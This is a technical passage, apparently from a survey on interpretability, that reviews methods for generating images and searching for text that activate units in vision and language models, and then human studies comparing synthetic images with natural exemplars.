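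The comparison most relevant to the generator's influence covers 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images for each. Carnemolla and colleagues examined "core" features, which belong to the object, for 15 of the classes and "spurious" features, such as a typical background, for the other 15. A score of 100 means every image activated the target.

| Prompt | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the class | 86.4 | 43.1 |
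| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| DiffExplainer | 47.7 | 33.2 |
| DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 |

For core features, using the class name as the prompt worked almost as well as optimising the prompt. Stable Diffusion has already learned in detail what each object looks like, and the classifier recognises the images it generates. A realistic picture of a dog therefore shows little about a particular classifier except that it recognises dogs. For spurious features, the optimised prompts did better by 20 points, which suggests that the search found something specific to the classifier. But even this difference is uncertain, because there were only 15 classes and the standard deviations were above 30 points.

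Carnemolla and colleagues also started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" when the target was "tiger", and the search still recovered features of the right class. This is evidence that the starting prompt doesn't determine the result. The experiment doesn't test for details that Stable Diffusion adds to every picture of a tiger.

### The prompt bottleneck

Prompts work less well for units that respond to something with no obvious name. For example, a unit might have an activation of 5 for gravel with rounded stones and 0 for gravel with sharp ones. If the prompt "gravel" produces both kinds equally often, the average activation is 2.5. To raise it, the optimiser has to find a prompt that yields only rounded stones, and the nearest one may be "river bed". The picture then also contains water, which does not affect the unit's activation.

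Zhou and colleagues call this an information bottleneck. They prove that, for a given average activation, the best prompt produces images at least as far from the generator's ordinary output as those an unrestricted method would need. The extra distance is at least the distance between the prompt's images and the ideal ones. The theorem doesn't determine how large this is for real units, which depends on how much a prompt can express.

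Their experiments suggest that words are much more restrictive than soft prompts. For one internal feature, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer averaged 15.3 over 100 features, so soft prompts can activate internal features strongly. However, its pictures often had a different subject from the photographs that most activated the same feature. This is a judgement by eye, but we would expect it if soft prompts had to add unrelated content to raise the activation.

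### Tilting the distribution of natural images

Zhou and colleagues avoid prompts by guiding the diffusion model directly with the unit's activation. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\exp(\beta s(x)),$$

in which $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under the generative model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. The formula follows from a simple requirement. We want images with an average activation of $m$ that otherwise stay as close as possible to natural ones, where closeness means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$. With multipliers $\beta$ for the activation and $\lambda$ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, the quantity to minimise is

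$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - \beta\sum_x q(x)s(x) - \lambda\sum_x q(x).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero gives $\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \beta s(x) + \text{constant}$, which is the formula above. A higher target $m$ requires a larger $\beta$.

A natural-image prior keeps noise out only as long as the guidance strength $\beta$ isn't too high. Suppose that 1% of natural images show gravel, with an activation of 5, and that nearly all the rest have an activation of 0. With $\beta = 1$, each gravel image becomes $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely relative to the others, so gravel makes up 60% of the samples. With $\beta = 2$, it makes up more than 99%. Now suppose a kind of noise has an activation of 20 but a natural probability of only $10^{-20}$. Activation maximisation would choose this noise, but it makes up a negligible share of the samples at $\beta = 1$ and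 $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 3$, it makes up about 97% of them.

Unlike a maximum, the formula describes a whole population of images, which answers the complaint that the peak of a distribution is untypical. EnergyDPS generates one image at a time:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one.
3. Compute the unit's activation on this estimate, and its gradient with respect to the noisy image.
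4. Take an ordinary denoising step, then move the image a little along the gradient.
5. Repeat until no noise is left.

The samples only approximate the formula. Exact sampling would require knowing how the guidance changes the distribution at every noise level, which is unknown. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single estimate, which is poor early in the process. In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switched the guidance off whenever the activation passed a cap. They acknowledge that they gave up exactness for a method that works on any unit without further training. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

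They tested the three methods on 100 transcoder features of their convolutional DINOv3 model, so the results cover neither transformers nor neurons. They tuned the methods to produce similar activations, then scored the images with QualiCLIP and NRQM, which estimate image quality without a reference image.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
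| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

EnergyDPS clearly scores best on QualiCLIP, but on NRQM it practically ties with DiffExplainer, whose images Zhou and colleagues regard as misleading. Both metrics measure how good an image looks, regardless of whether it shows the right thing, and diffusion models learn to produce good-looking images.

### Revealing the unit or filling in the picture

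Researchers disagree about whether such pictures can be trusted. Fel and colleagues hold that it is impossible to separate the studied network's contribution from the generative model's, and Görgün and colleagues see the same drawback. *Feature Visualization* had already raised the problem in 2017. Zhou and colleagues reply that no method is free of it, because even a penalty on roughness is an assumption about images, though a crude one, and leaves its own artifacts in the result. They add that a network trained on natural images is best explained with natural images.

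Every constraint adds something to the image, but some additions are harder to spot than others. Any viewer can recognise the blur caused by too much smoothing. The objects a generative model adds are harder to detect because they look plausible and appear in plausible places.

Even a perfect generative model would add features that don't affect the unit's activation. Suppose that 90% of the lizards in natural images are on gravel, and that a unit has an activation of 5 for any lizard, with or without gravel. The formula $p(x)\exp(\beta s(x))$ multiplies the probability of every lizard image by the same factor, so 90% of the lizards in the samples are still on gravel. The gravel comes entirely from $p$. The samples correctly represent the natural images that activate the unit, but they don't separate the cause of the activation from what accompanies it, and making that separation was the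 main reason to construct images instead of searching a dataset for them.

Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model towards one feature while also guiding it, with increasing strength, towards a text description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the subject of the pictures changed completely. The researchers present this as an argument against adding a second objective. The result also implies that many different pictures activate the feature equally well, so without the shark prompt, the generative model determines which of them is produced.

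However, a generative model doesn't make every unit look meaningful. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to generate four images for each of 100 random neurons from the same convolutional network and each of 100 transcoder features. The language model GPT-5.4 then rated how clearly each set of four images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features, and 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. If the diffusion model alone were responsible for the clear pictures, the neurons should have scored as high as the features. The shared concept in a set of pictures therefore seems to depend on the unit, even if much of the detail does not.

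Changing the generative model would be a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues replaced their model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and NRQM hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But the scores measure only quality, and it matters more whether the two models produced the same patterns for the same feature. Patterns that appear with both models are more likely to come from the unit.

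A generative model can also cause the opposite error by removing features that the unit responds to. If a neuron is sensitive to a texture that no photograph contains, the model will suppress that texture, and Zhou and colleagues accept that their method may miss such evidence. This is harmless when studying how the neuron behaves on photographs, but it can hide weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

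A better test than image quality is whether the pictures help to predict the unit's activation on new photographs. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, ran such a test on two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, although for sparse autoencoder latents and not for neurons. They start from a photograph instead of noise, and change the vector $h$ of each patch where the latent is active:

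$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,g_k(h)\,d_k,$$

where $g_k(h)$ is the strength of latent $k$, $d_k$ is its direction, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which to strengthen or weaken it. A trained decoder then turns the changed vectors back into an image. For a latent whose top photographs all showed birds with pale tails, strengthening it turned the tail feathers bright white, which made pose or flight a less likely explanation.

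Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about each of 1,000 latents and asked which of two similar photographs activated the latent more, so that guessing would be right half the time. For DINOv3 on photographs of North American birds, the accuracies were:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top photographs | 66.3% |
| Top photographs and decoded pictures | 68.2% |
| Top photographs and photographs with low activation | 73.0% |
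| All three | 74.8% |

The decoded pictures therefore contain some information about the latents, but less than ordinary photographs that don't activate them. Adding the pictures to photographs that do and don't activate the latents raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%.

Gu and colleagues also checked how the target latent responded to their edits. Single latents of the patch vectors changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Latents of the class token, which they steered through a combination of patch latents, did so 87.0% of the time. A decoded picture can therefore seem to show clearly what a latent responds to, even when the latent hardly responds to the picture or responds in the wrong direction. Running the finished picture through the network again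 takes little compute and can catch such cases, whichever generative model produced it.

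## Searching for text that activates a language model neuron

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, because tokens can't change gradually. A search over one-token texts doesn't need a gradient, because it can try every token. *Language Model Features*, a web article, ran all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary through the smallest version of the model in about two seconds and, for each of a few coordinates of the blocks' outputs, noted which token gave the highest value. But every further token multiplies the number of possible texts by 50,257. At the same speed, trying every two-token text would take about 28 hours, and trying every three-token text about 160 years. A search for longer texts can try only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs a way to choose which to try.

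### Optimised vectors that match no word

Token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, can change gradually, so we could run gradient ascent on them instead and then replace each optimised vector with the nearest token. But token embeddings are isolated points in the space of possible vectors, and nothing in the objective keeps the optimised vectors near them.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) compared optimised input vectors with real words. They sampled 924 units across BERT's 12 layers and optimised a single input vector for each. The units were coordinates of the 768-number vectors output by the feedforward layers, so they were not neurons in the sense used here. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real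 word for each unit. The optimised and real-word vectors had similar lengths, so most of the difference in activation must come from their direction.

The cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest word averaged 0.124, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". An average of 0.124 is about what chance would give. The cosine between random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, and the largest of 30,522 such values, one for each entry in BERT's vocabulary, is typically about four standard deviations, or 0.15. This estimate is rough because real embeddings don't point evenly in all directions, but it suggests that the nearest word carries almost no information about the optimised vector. For 99.7% of the units, the nearest word was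 not the one that activated the unit most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units don't encode words, and that describing a unit by words is unfaithful because words reach only 3% of the possible activation. The second claim is doubtful. BERT normally receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so an activation of 42.5 may never occur in use. A description can be faithful to the unit's behaviour on text without covering vectors that no text produces. The researchers acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs like those found for image models.

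*Language Model Features* also reports that, for several coordinates, this kind of ascent returned the same tokens from a trained Llama model as from an untrained one. Those tokens can't reflect anything the model learned, which is a reason to distrust the method.

### Blending tokens

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to keep the optimiser closer to real words. At each position in the text, they optimised a set of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, and gave the network the weighted average of the words' embeddings. The Gumbel-softmax method, which DEXTER later used to choose words for its prompts, then gradually forces the blend towards a single word:

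$$p_v = \text{softmax}_v\!\left(\frac{\log q_v + g_v}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $q_v$ is the current weight of word $v$, $g_v$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at a temperature of 1, but their weights become 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1.

The network was small and used a design that predates transformers. It had two halves, both trained on image captions. One predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the scene. In both halves, the constructed texts activated the target units more than the best fragments found by searching real text did.

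For one unit in the visual half, the real fragment with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48. The search produced five words, mostly foods, with no grammar, and reached 64. In real captions, the names of foods nearly always come with words like "a" and "and", so captions alone could not have shown that the unit doesn't need those words. In the language half, the best real fragment for the unit that predicts "race" mentioned only a horse, while the constructed text mentioned both horses and motorcycles. This suggests that the unit also responds to motorcycles, but a text containing both doesn't show that motorcycles alone would activate it.

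Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same method to BERT, with much less success. They started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, but the search often ended with a lower activation than the starting sentence's. In one successful run they display, the activation rose only from 0.0436 to 0.0570. They don't specify which part of BERT's blocks their neurons come from.

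They traced one failure to the blending. At one position in a sentence, "hands" activated the neuron more than any other word, but its weight in the blend was very low, so lowering the temperature eliminated it. The remaining candidates were three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and that a neuron multiplies them, much as a gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. Words A, B and C have embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.6, 0.6). An equal blend of A and B is (1, 1), which gives an activation of 1, and adding any of C lowers it, so the optimiser drops C. As the temperature falls, the blend collapses to either A or B, and both give an activation of 0, although C alone would have given 0.36.

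Another cause may be that the neuron responds to one token but not to tokens with similar embeddings. In one case, "for" strongly activated a neuron, but its nearest neighbours in embedding space did not. The gradient then gives little indication of which word would activate the neuron.

Blending worked fairly well on BERT when Bäuerle and Wexler tried to reconstruct a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, which constrain the text much more than one neuron does. Baeumel and colleagues got a similar result with plain gradient ascent. When they optimised a vector to activate 250 units that respond strongly to a particular word, the embedding nearest to the vector was that word's own in 67% of cases. The difficulty is therefore partly that a single neuron determines little about its input.

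### Proposing swaps and testing them

More recent methods mostly work on real tokens throughout. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, distinguishes several ways to do this. A language model can propose texts, but only ones it would write anyway. Researchers can also train a model to write activating inputs, but this takes a lot of computation. Discrete search, the approach the framework supports, edits the text directly and needs no training.

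Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues developed to visualise neurons, is a discrete search. It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding text that makes chat models produce objectionable content. GCG usually finds gibberish, so EPO adds a penalty for unnatural text. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, it maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t),$$

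where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $C(t)$ is the cross-entropy, the average over the tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gave each one. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. A value of 3 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^3 \approx 20$ equally likely tokens, and that number is the text's perplexity.

The right penalty weight $\lambda$ differs from neuron to neuron, so EPO uses eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one text for each. It proceeds as follows:

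1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at every position. From this, estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the objective there.
3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one of the promising ones.
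5. Run all 256 copies through the model to obtain their real activations and cross-entropies.
6. For each of the eight weights, select the copy with the best score.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been 300 rounds.

The search uses the gradient only to choose candidate swaps, because the gradient's estimate is reliable for small changes and replacing a token is a large change. The forward passes in step 5 determine which swaps are kept.

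Step 6 is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose there are four candidate texts and three penalty weights:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1.7 | −1 | −13 |
| B | 5 | 4.5 | 4.55 | 0.5 | −17.5 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 6.2 | −1 | −33 |
| D | 5.5 | 6 | 4.9 | −0.5 | −24.5 |

The lightest penalty selects C, which has the highest activation and is the least natural. The middle one selects B and the heaviest selects A. All three go on to the next round. If we added a weight of 0.3, it would also select C, and the next round would start with two copies of C. Thompson and colleagues tried forbidding such duplicates, but the results were substantially worse.

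No weight selects D, even though no other text both activates the neuron more strongly and is more natural. D lies below the straight line between B and C on a graph of activation against cross-entropy, and a weighted sum can select only texts on the outer edge of the plotted points. The eight remaining texts are therefore some of the best compromises between activation and naturalness, but not all of them.

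The search still often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO picks a penalty weight at random and keeps only the best text for that weight. Within about ten rounds of such a restart, the texts are typically much better than before at all penalty weights.

### What the search found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six feedforward neurons in Pythia-12B. These are three of the texts that it found for a neuron in layer 12:

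| Text | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 57 |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un" | 6.00 | 642 |
| "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.78 | 14,559 |

All three texts end where "unscathed" would be a natural continuation, so the neuron may help to predict that word. The last text activates the neuron about 50% more than the first, but would be much harder to interpret on its own. The trade-off is steeper for a neuron in layer 7, whose activation reached only 0.22 at a perplexity of 41 but 3.41 at about 3,100.

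A closer study of one neuron in layer 10 used 60 runs from different random starts. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo", and also to misspellings such as "exmaple". A dataset search would find these misspellings only if the dataset contained them.

Some of the constructed texts combine several of these expressions, as in "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately, and that including more than one raises its activation. The evidence for this is mixed. The text with "example f.ie." produced an activation of 7.43, barely above the 7.34 from a much more natural text ending in "so for example". The two texts with the highest activations, both above 10, contain only ordinary expressions surrounded by odd words. A better test would add a second phrase while leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

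The comparison set was the 64 examples that activated the neuron most in a search of 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the Pile's average of 3.7 for passages of this length, the constructed texts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples. Less natural constructed texts had still higher activations.

However, the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. At activations below about 5, the neuron also responds to many texts unrelated to examples, so a single run could have missed the pattern. The six neurons described above had one run each, so the texts found for them may also be far from the best available.

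The search found texts that activated one layer 3 neuron above its dataset maximum of 4.6, but these texts did little to explain the neuron. Some contained words for components, while others contained numbered list items or the word "depending".

### When no single swap helps

A search that changes one token at a time can't reach a text that requires two changes at once. Suppose a neuron responds to a word that consists of two tokens, and the current text has an activation of 3. Swapping in either token alone lowers the activation to 1, so the search stops at 3, even though swapping in both would raise it to 6. Thompson and colleagues describe the same problem with fluency, since half a word makes a text less natural.

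*ContextBench* tests two ways of making larger changes to the text. EPO-Assist gives the current texts to the language model GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds the variations it writes to the population. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, the method keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation, keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%, and has LLaDA fill in the rest.

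The targets were 102 sparse autoencoder latents, rather than neurons, from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The benchmark divides each activation by the highest value among the latent's stored dataset examples, and includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes repetitive text, which is highly predictable.

| Method | Average relative activation | Latents on which it beat the dataset examples |
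|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17% |

GPT-4o alone did poorly even though it received a description of each latent and its top dataset examples. One description was misleading because the latent responded mostly to the number 1, a pattern that EPO found but GPT-4o missed. For another latent, the top examples named recent celebrities, but EPO showed that famous people from the past activated it more.

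The advantage over the dataset examples is probably smaller than these averages suggest. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues regarded a cross-entropy above about 6 as outside the normal range for their 12-token texts. The averages are also distorted because some dataset examples score as high as 35, although none should exceed 1. The win rates, which are less sensitive to this distortion, show a clear advantage for EPO over the dataset examples but only a modest one for the extensions over plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of the latents and lost on 37%.

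Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, investigated why these searches get stuck. Their targets were also latents, 486 of them from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. On a smaller set of 50 latents, they examined how well the gradient predicts useful token swaps. Among the swaps GCG proposed, those with the best gradient estimates were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those with worse estimates, though they included a disproportionate share of the largest gains. The gradient also underestimated the effect of many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

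Chance also played a large part in GCG's results. On a set of difficult latents, the best and worst of several runs from the same starting text typically differed by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. Starting from text the model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

ADAPT, their method, addresses these problems in several ways:

- It begins with beam search, which builds texts token by token from the model's own predictions and keeps the most activating ones at each step.
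- It then improves the texts with two kinds of swap, half of them proposed by the gradient and half drawn from tokens that the model considers likely.
- It divides the texts into three groups that don't compete for all of the places, so one early success can't displace everything else.
- It introduces the fluency penalty gradually, so that the early search is almost free to produce odd text.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST, a method based on beam search alone. They measured each text's activation relative to the strongest dataset example, and its rank among the top 15 examples. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the latents, EPO on 79% and BEAST on 84%. GCG did well in early layers and BEAST in late ones. These two methods tended to fail on different latents, which helps to explain why combining their approaches worked.

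GCG also beat EPO on 63% of the latents, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG on 92%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different rules. *ContextBench* excludes unnatural text, which GCG often produces, while Cardoso and colleagues score texts on activation alone. They also used GCG to improve six independent texts and kept the best, whereas EPO's population tends to fill up with slight variations of one text. They ran EPO for only 50 rounds instead of the original 300. Neither comparison used neurons, so we can't tell from them which method works best on a feedforward layer.

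### Whether natural text is easier to interpret

Cardoso and colleagues added a constant fluency penalty to GCG to discourage gibberish, but found little benefit. Stronger penalties made it harder to reach high activations, so the penalty did not help the search avoid getting stuck.

Three people, one of them an author, then rated texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but texts from ADAPT were rated significantly higher than those from GCG with or without the penalty. For GCG, ratings correlated positively with activation (0.65). Finding text that activates a latent more strongly therefore seems to help more than making weakly activating text read better.

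This result may not apply to neurons. The raters saw an explanation of each latent and its strongest dataset examples before judging the texts, so they only had to recognise a pattern, whereas someone interpreting an unfamiliar neuron has to discover it. Researchers also choose latents because they expect each to represent one thing, and if it does, the strongest input is likely to show it. Extreme inputs to a neuron with several unrelated uses may be harder to read, so a fluency penalty could be more useful. Nobody has run the same test on feedforward neurons.

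### What search adds to a dataset

The clearest benefit of searching for text is that it can find texts that a dataset lacks, such as rare misspellings or combinations that nobody has written. For example, Cardoso and colleagues maximised two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, and obtained a text containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character).

EPO's advantage over dataset search is less certain for natural text. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a search of 100 million tokens of the Pile. They used random directions in the vectors passed between blocks, rather than individual neurons, and tested 50 at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. EPO reached the highest activations when cross-entropy was not limited, but the dataset search did slightly better when they considered only constructed texts with a cross-entropy below 6. Much of EPO's advantage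 therefore came from unusual text, although it can sometimes do better with natural text too, as it did for the layer 10 neuron.

Search can also help separate properties that occur together, if one checks which parts of the result matter. A constructed text may contain tokens left over from the random start, just as an optimised image may contain noise. Thompson and colleagues therefore tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how far the activation fell. For a neuron in layer 2, the important tokens were near the end of the text, while for one in layer 17 the earlier context mattered more. The same test on the "race" unit would show whether its activation depends on the horses, the motorcycles or both.

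All this takes a lot of computation. One EPO run on Pythia-12B takes about 200 seconds on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, so the 60 runs for the layer 10 neuron would take over three hours. The model has 36 layers with 20,480 neurons each, or 737,280 in total. A single run for each would take

$$737{,}280 \times 200 \text{ s} \approx 4.7 \text{ GPU-years},$$

and a single run is often not enough, so search is practical only for a few neurons of particular interest.

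### Starting from the model's output

Some latents never activate on any text in a dataset, and researchers call them "dead". A search guided by activation has trouble with these because an inactive latent usually has an activation of exactly zero and provides no gradient, so all the candidate texts score the same.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, studied 1,850 apparently dead sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B and found inputs that activate many of them, using the latents' effects on the model's output. They multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into token scores, which shows the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. They also forced each latent to a high value and noted which token scores changed most. From these tokens they made 1,450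 short sequences, and a language model wrote another 150 sentences based on descriptions of the tokens.

For the vectors that travel between blocks, 62% of the latents activated on at least one of these texts, compared with only 9.1% for the feedforward layers. This difference may be partly because Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output. A direction that promotes a word in the output therefore resembles the embedding of that word, which is still present in the vectors between blocks.

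The approach depends on latents promoting words similar to those that activate them, but not all latents do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that responds to text about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "bidding war". They compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 latents and found the two similar for only 41.

The results show that a latent can appear "dead" because the dataset was too narrow. They are weaker evidence that the revived latents represent anything meaningful, because any activation above zero counted as success. In 73% of the successes, the text was only the marker that opens every input, followed by a single token. Testing the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much the information from the output contributed.

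## Comparing synthetic images with real ones in tests on people

The main alternative to constructing an image for a unit is to look at the photographs that activate it most, called its natural exemplars. People can nearly always recognise what these photographs show, so synthetic images are worth the extra computation only if they help people understand a unit in ways that exemplars don't. Several research groups have tested this on volunteers or paid online workers, mostly with convolutional networks.

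### Problems with choosing photographs

Exemplars can leave it unclear whether a neuron responds to lizards or to gravel, and how a researcher selects them can add further problems. If the researcher shows only the few with the highest activations, the result depends on which rare photographs the dataset happens to contain. Zhou and colleagues show that replacing this selection with smooth weights doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each photograph is weighted in proportion to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weighting favours high activations. If the top three photographs have activations of 10, 9 and 8 and $\beta = 3$, their relative weights are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, so the explanation depends almost entirely on one photograph.

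Another option is to set a cut-off and show a random sample of the photographs above it. Let $f(u)$ be the density of activation $u$ over natural images. Zhou and colleagues derive that the share of the selected images lying within a small distance $\delta$ of the cut-off $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{f(m)}{\int_m^\infty f(u)\,du}\,\delta.$$

If strong activations are rare, this share can be large. For example, suppose the number of photographs above a given activation falls tenfold each time the activation rises by 1. Then 90% of the photographs above a cut-off of 5 have activations between 5 and 6, so raising the cut-off to 6 would replace nearly all of the sample.

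It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zhou and colleagues prove that moving the cut-off even slightly can make the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new selections infinite. The divergence becomes infinite whenever an image that was possible before becomes impossible, however rare that image is. In their toy experiment, which used a two-dimensional distribution instead of images, they raised the average activation slightly, from 7 to 7.08. This moved 3.5% of the probability with a cut-off and 1.9% with smooth weighting, so the cut-off was less stable, but neither selection changed much.

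A single feature of their convolutional DINOv3 model is a more convincing example. Images generated to activate it moderately showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. Images with higher activations always contained a tennis ball, but their surroundings varied more. Anyone who saw only the images with the highest activations would call the feature a tennis ball detector and miss its response to courts. Synthetic images that maximise activation have the same problem.

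Vision transformers add a difficulty because a unit has a separate value at each patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines sparse autoencoder latents in the vectors passed between blocks. Many latents in early layers seem uninterpretable when a viewer sees only whole photographs, but make sense once the viewer also sees the patch that activates them most. One latent in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners that fit the patch grid, but not to the same corners when they fall across several patches. The photographs that activate it most could show a window, a book and a street sign, with nothing obvious in common.

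Feedforward neurons also have one value per patch, so their exemplars probably have the same problem. Ranking photographs by total activation can make it worse. If a neuron has an activation of 10 at one patch of a photograph and 0 at the other 195, the total is 10. A photograph with an activation of 0.1 at all 196 patches ranks higher, with a total of 19.6. For a neuron that responds to small details, it is therefore better to rank photographs by their highest activation at any one patch and to mark that patch.

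### Two kinds of test

Researchers have tested visualisations on people in two ways. In a prediction test, participants look at pictures made or selected for a unit, then predict how the unit responds to a new image. Their predictions are checked against the unit's actual response, so a picture that misrepresents the unit should lead to mistakes. In a rating test, participants score how clear a picture looks or how well it fits a description, and there is no correct answer to check their scores against.

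Only prediction tests give evidence about whether a synthetic image is faithful to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues obtained an image of a donut from a feather unit they had altered. Participants would presumably have rated the donut as clear, but it would not have helped them pick out photographs of feathers in a prediction test.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski and colleagues, 2020) reports the first careful prediction test. Participants had to pick which natural image strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. As references, some saw synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, while others saw natural exemplars. Guessing would have been right half the time.

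Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, so the images contained useful information. But participants shown natural exemplars were significantly more accurate, and also faster and more confident. The advantage held across most layers, for experts and lay people, and for both randomly chosen and hand-picked units. With one reference image instead of several, accuracy with synthetic images was 65%, again lower than with natural ones.

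Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine networks and 767 randomly chosen units, with more than 1,900 online workers. A trial went as follows:

1. On one side of the screen, the participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit. On the other side were nine that gave it strongly negative activations.
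2. Two photographs from ImageNet appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range of activations.
3. The participant chose the photograph that better matched the strongly activating references and rated their own confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen showed whether the answer was correct.

Each participant did 40 such trials, plus practice trials and five easy ones to check that they were paying attention. Thirty people judged each unit.

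Participants were about 80% accurate with natural exemplars for all nine networks. Zimmermann and colleagues tested synthetic images on seven networks, all convolutional, and accuracy was lower for all seven. Participants did significantly better with synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, as one would expect if adversarial training reduces sensitivity to fine patterns. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful, even for the adversarially trained network.

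Researchers had tuned the usual settings for GoogLeNet, so using them on other models could have put synthetic images at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the settings for each unit. They ran at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients were no longer shrinking. They also made the nine images as different from each other as possible, provided that the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. These precautions were reasonable, but another method might still have done better. The study did not test MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS, which constrain the image more tightly.

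Participants' confidence ratings were higher when they were right for almost all of the seven networks with natural exemplars, but for at most two with synthetic images. Feeling that they understood a synthetic image was therefore a poor guide to whether participants could predict the unit's response.

### Matching photographs without understanding the unit

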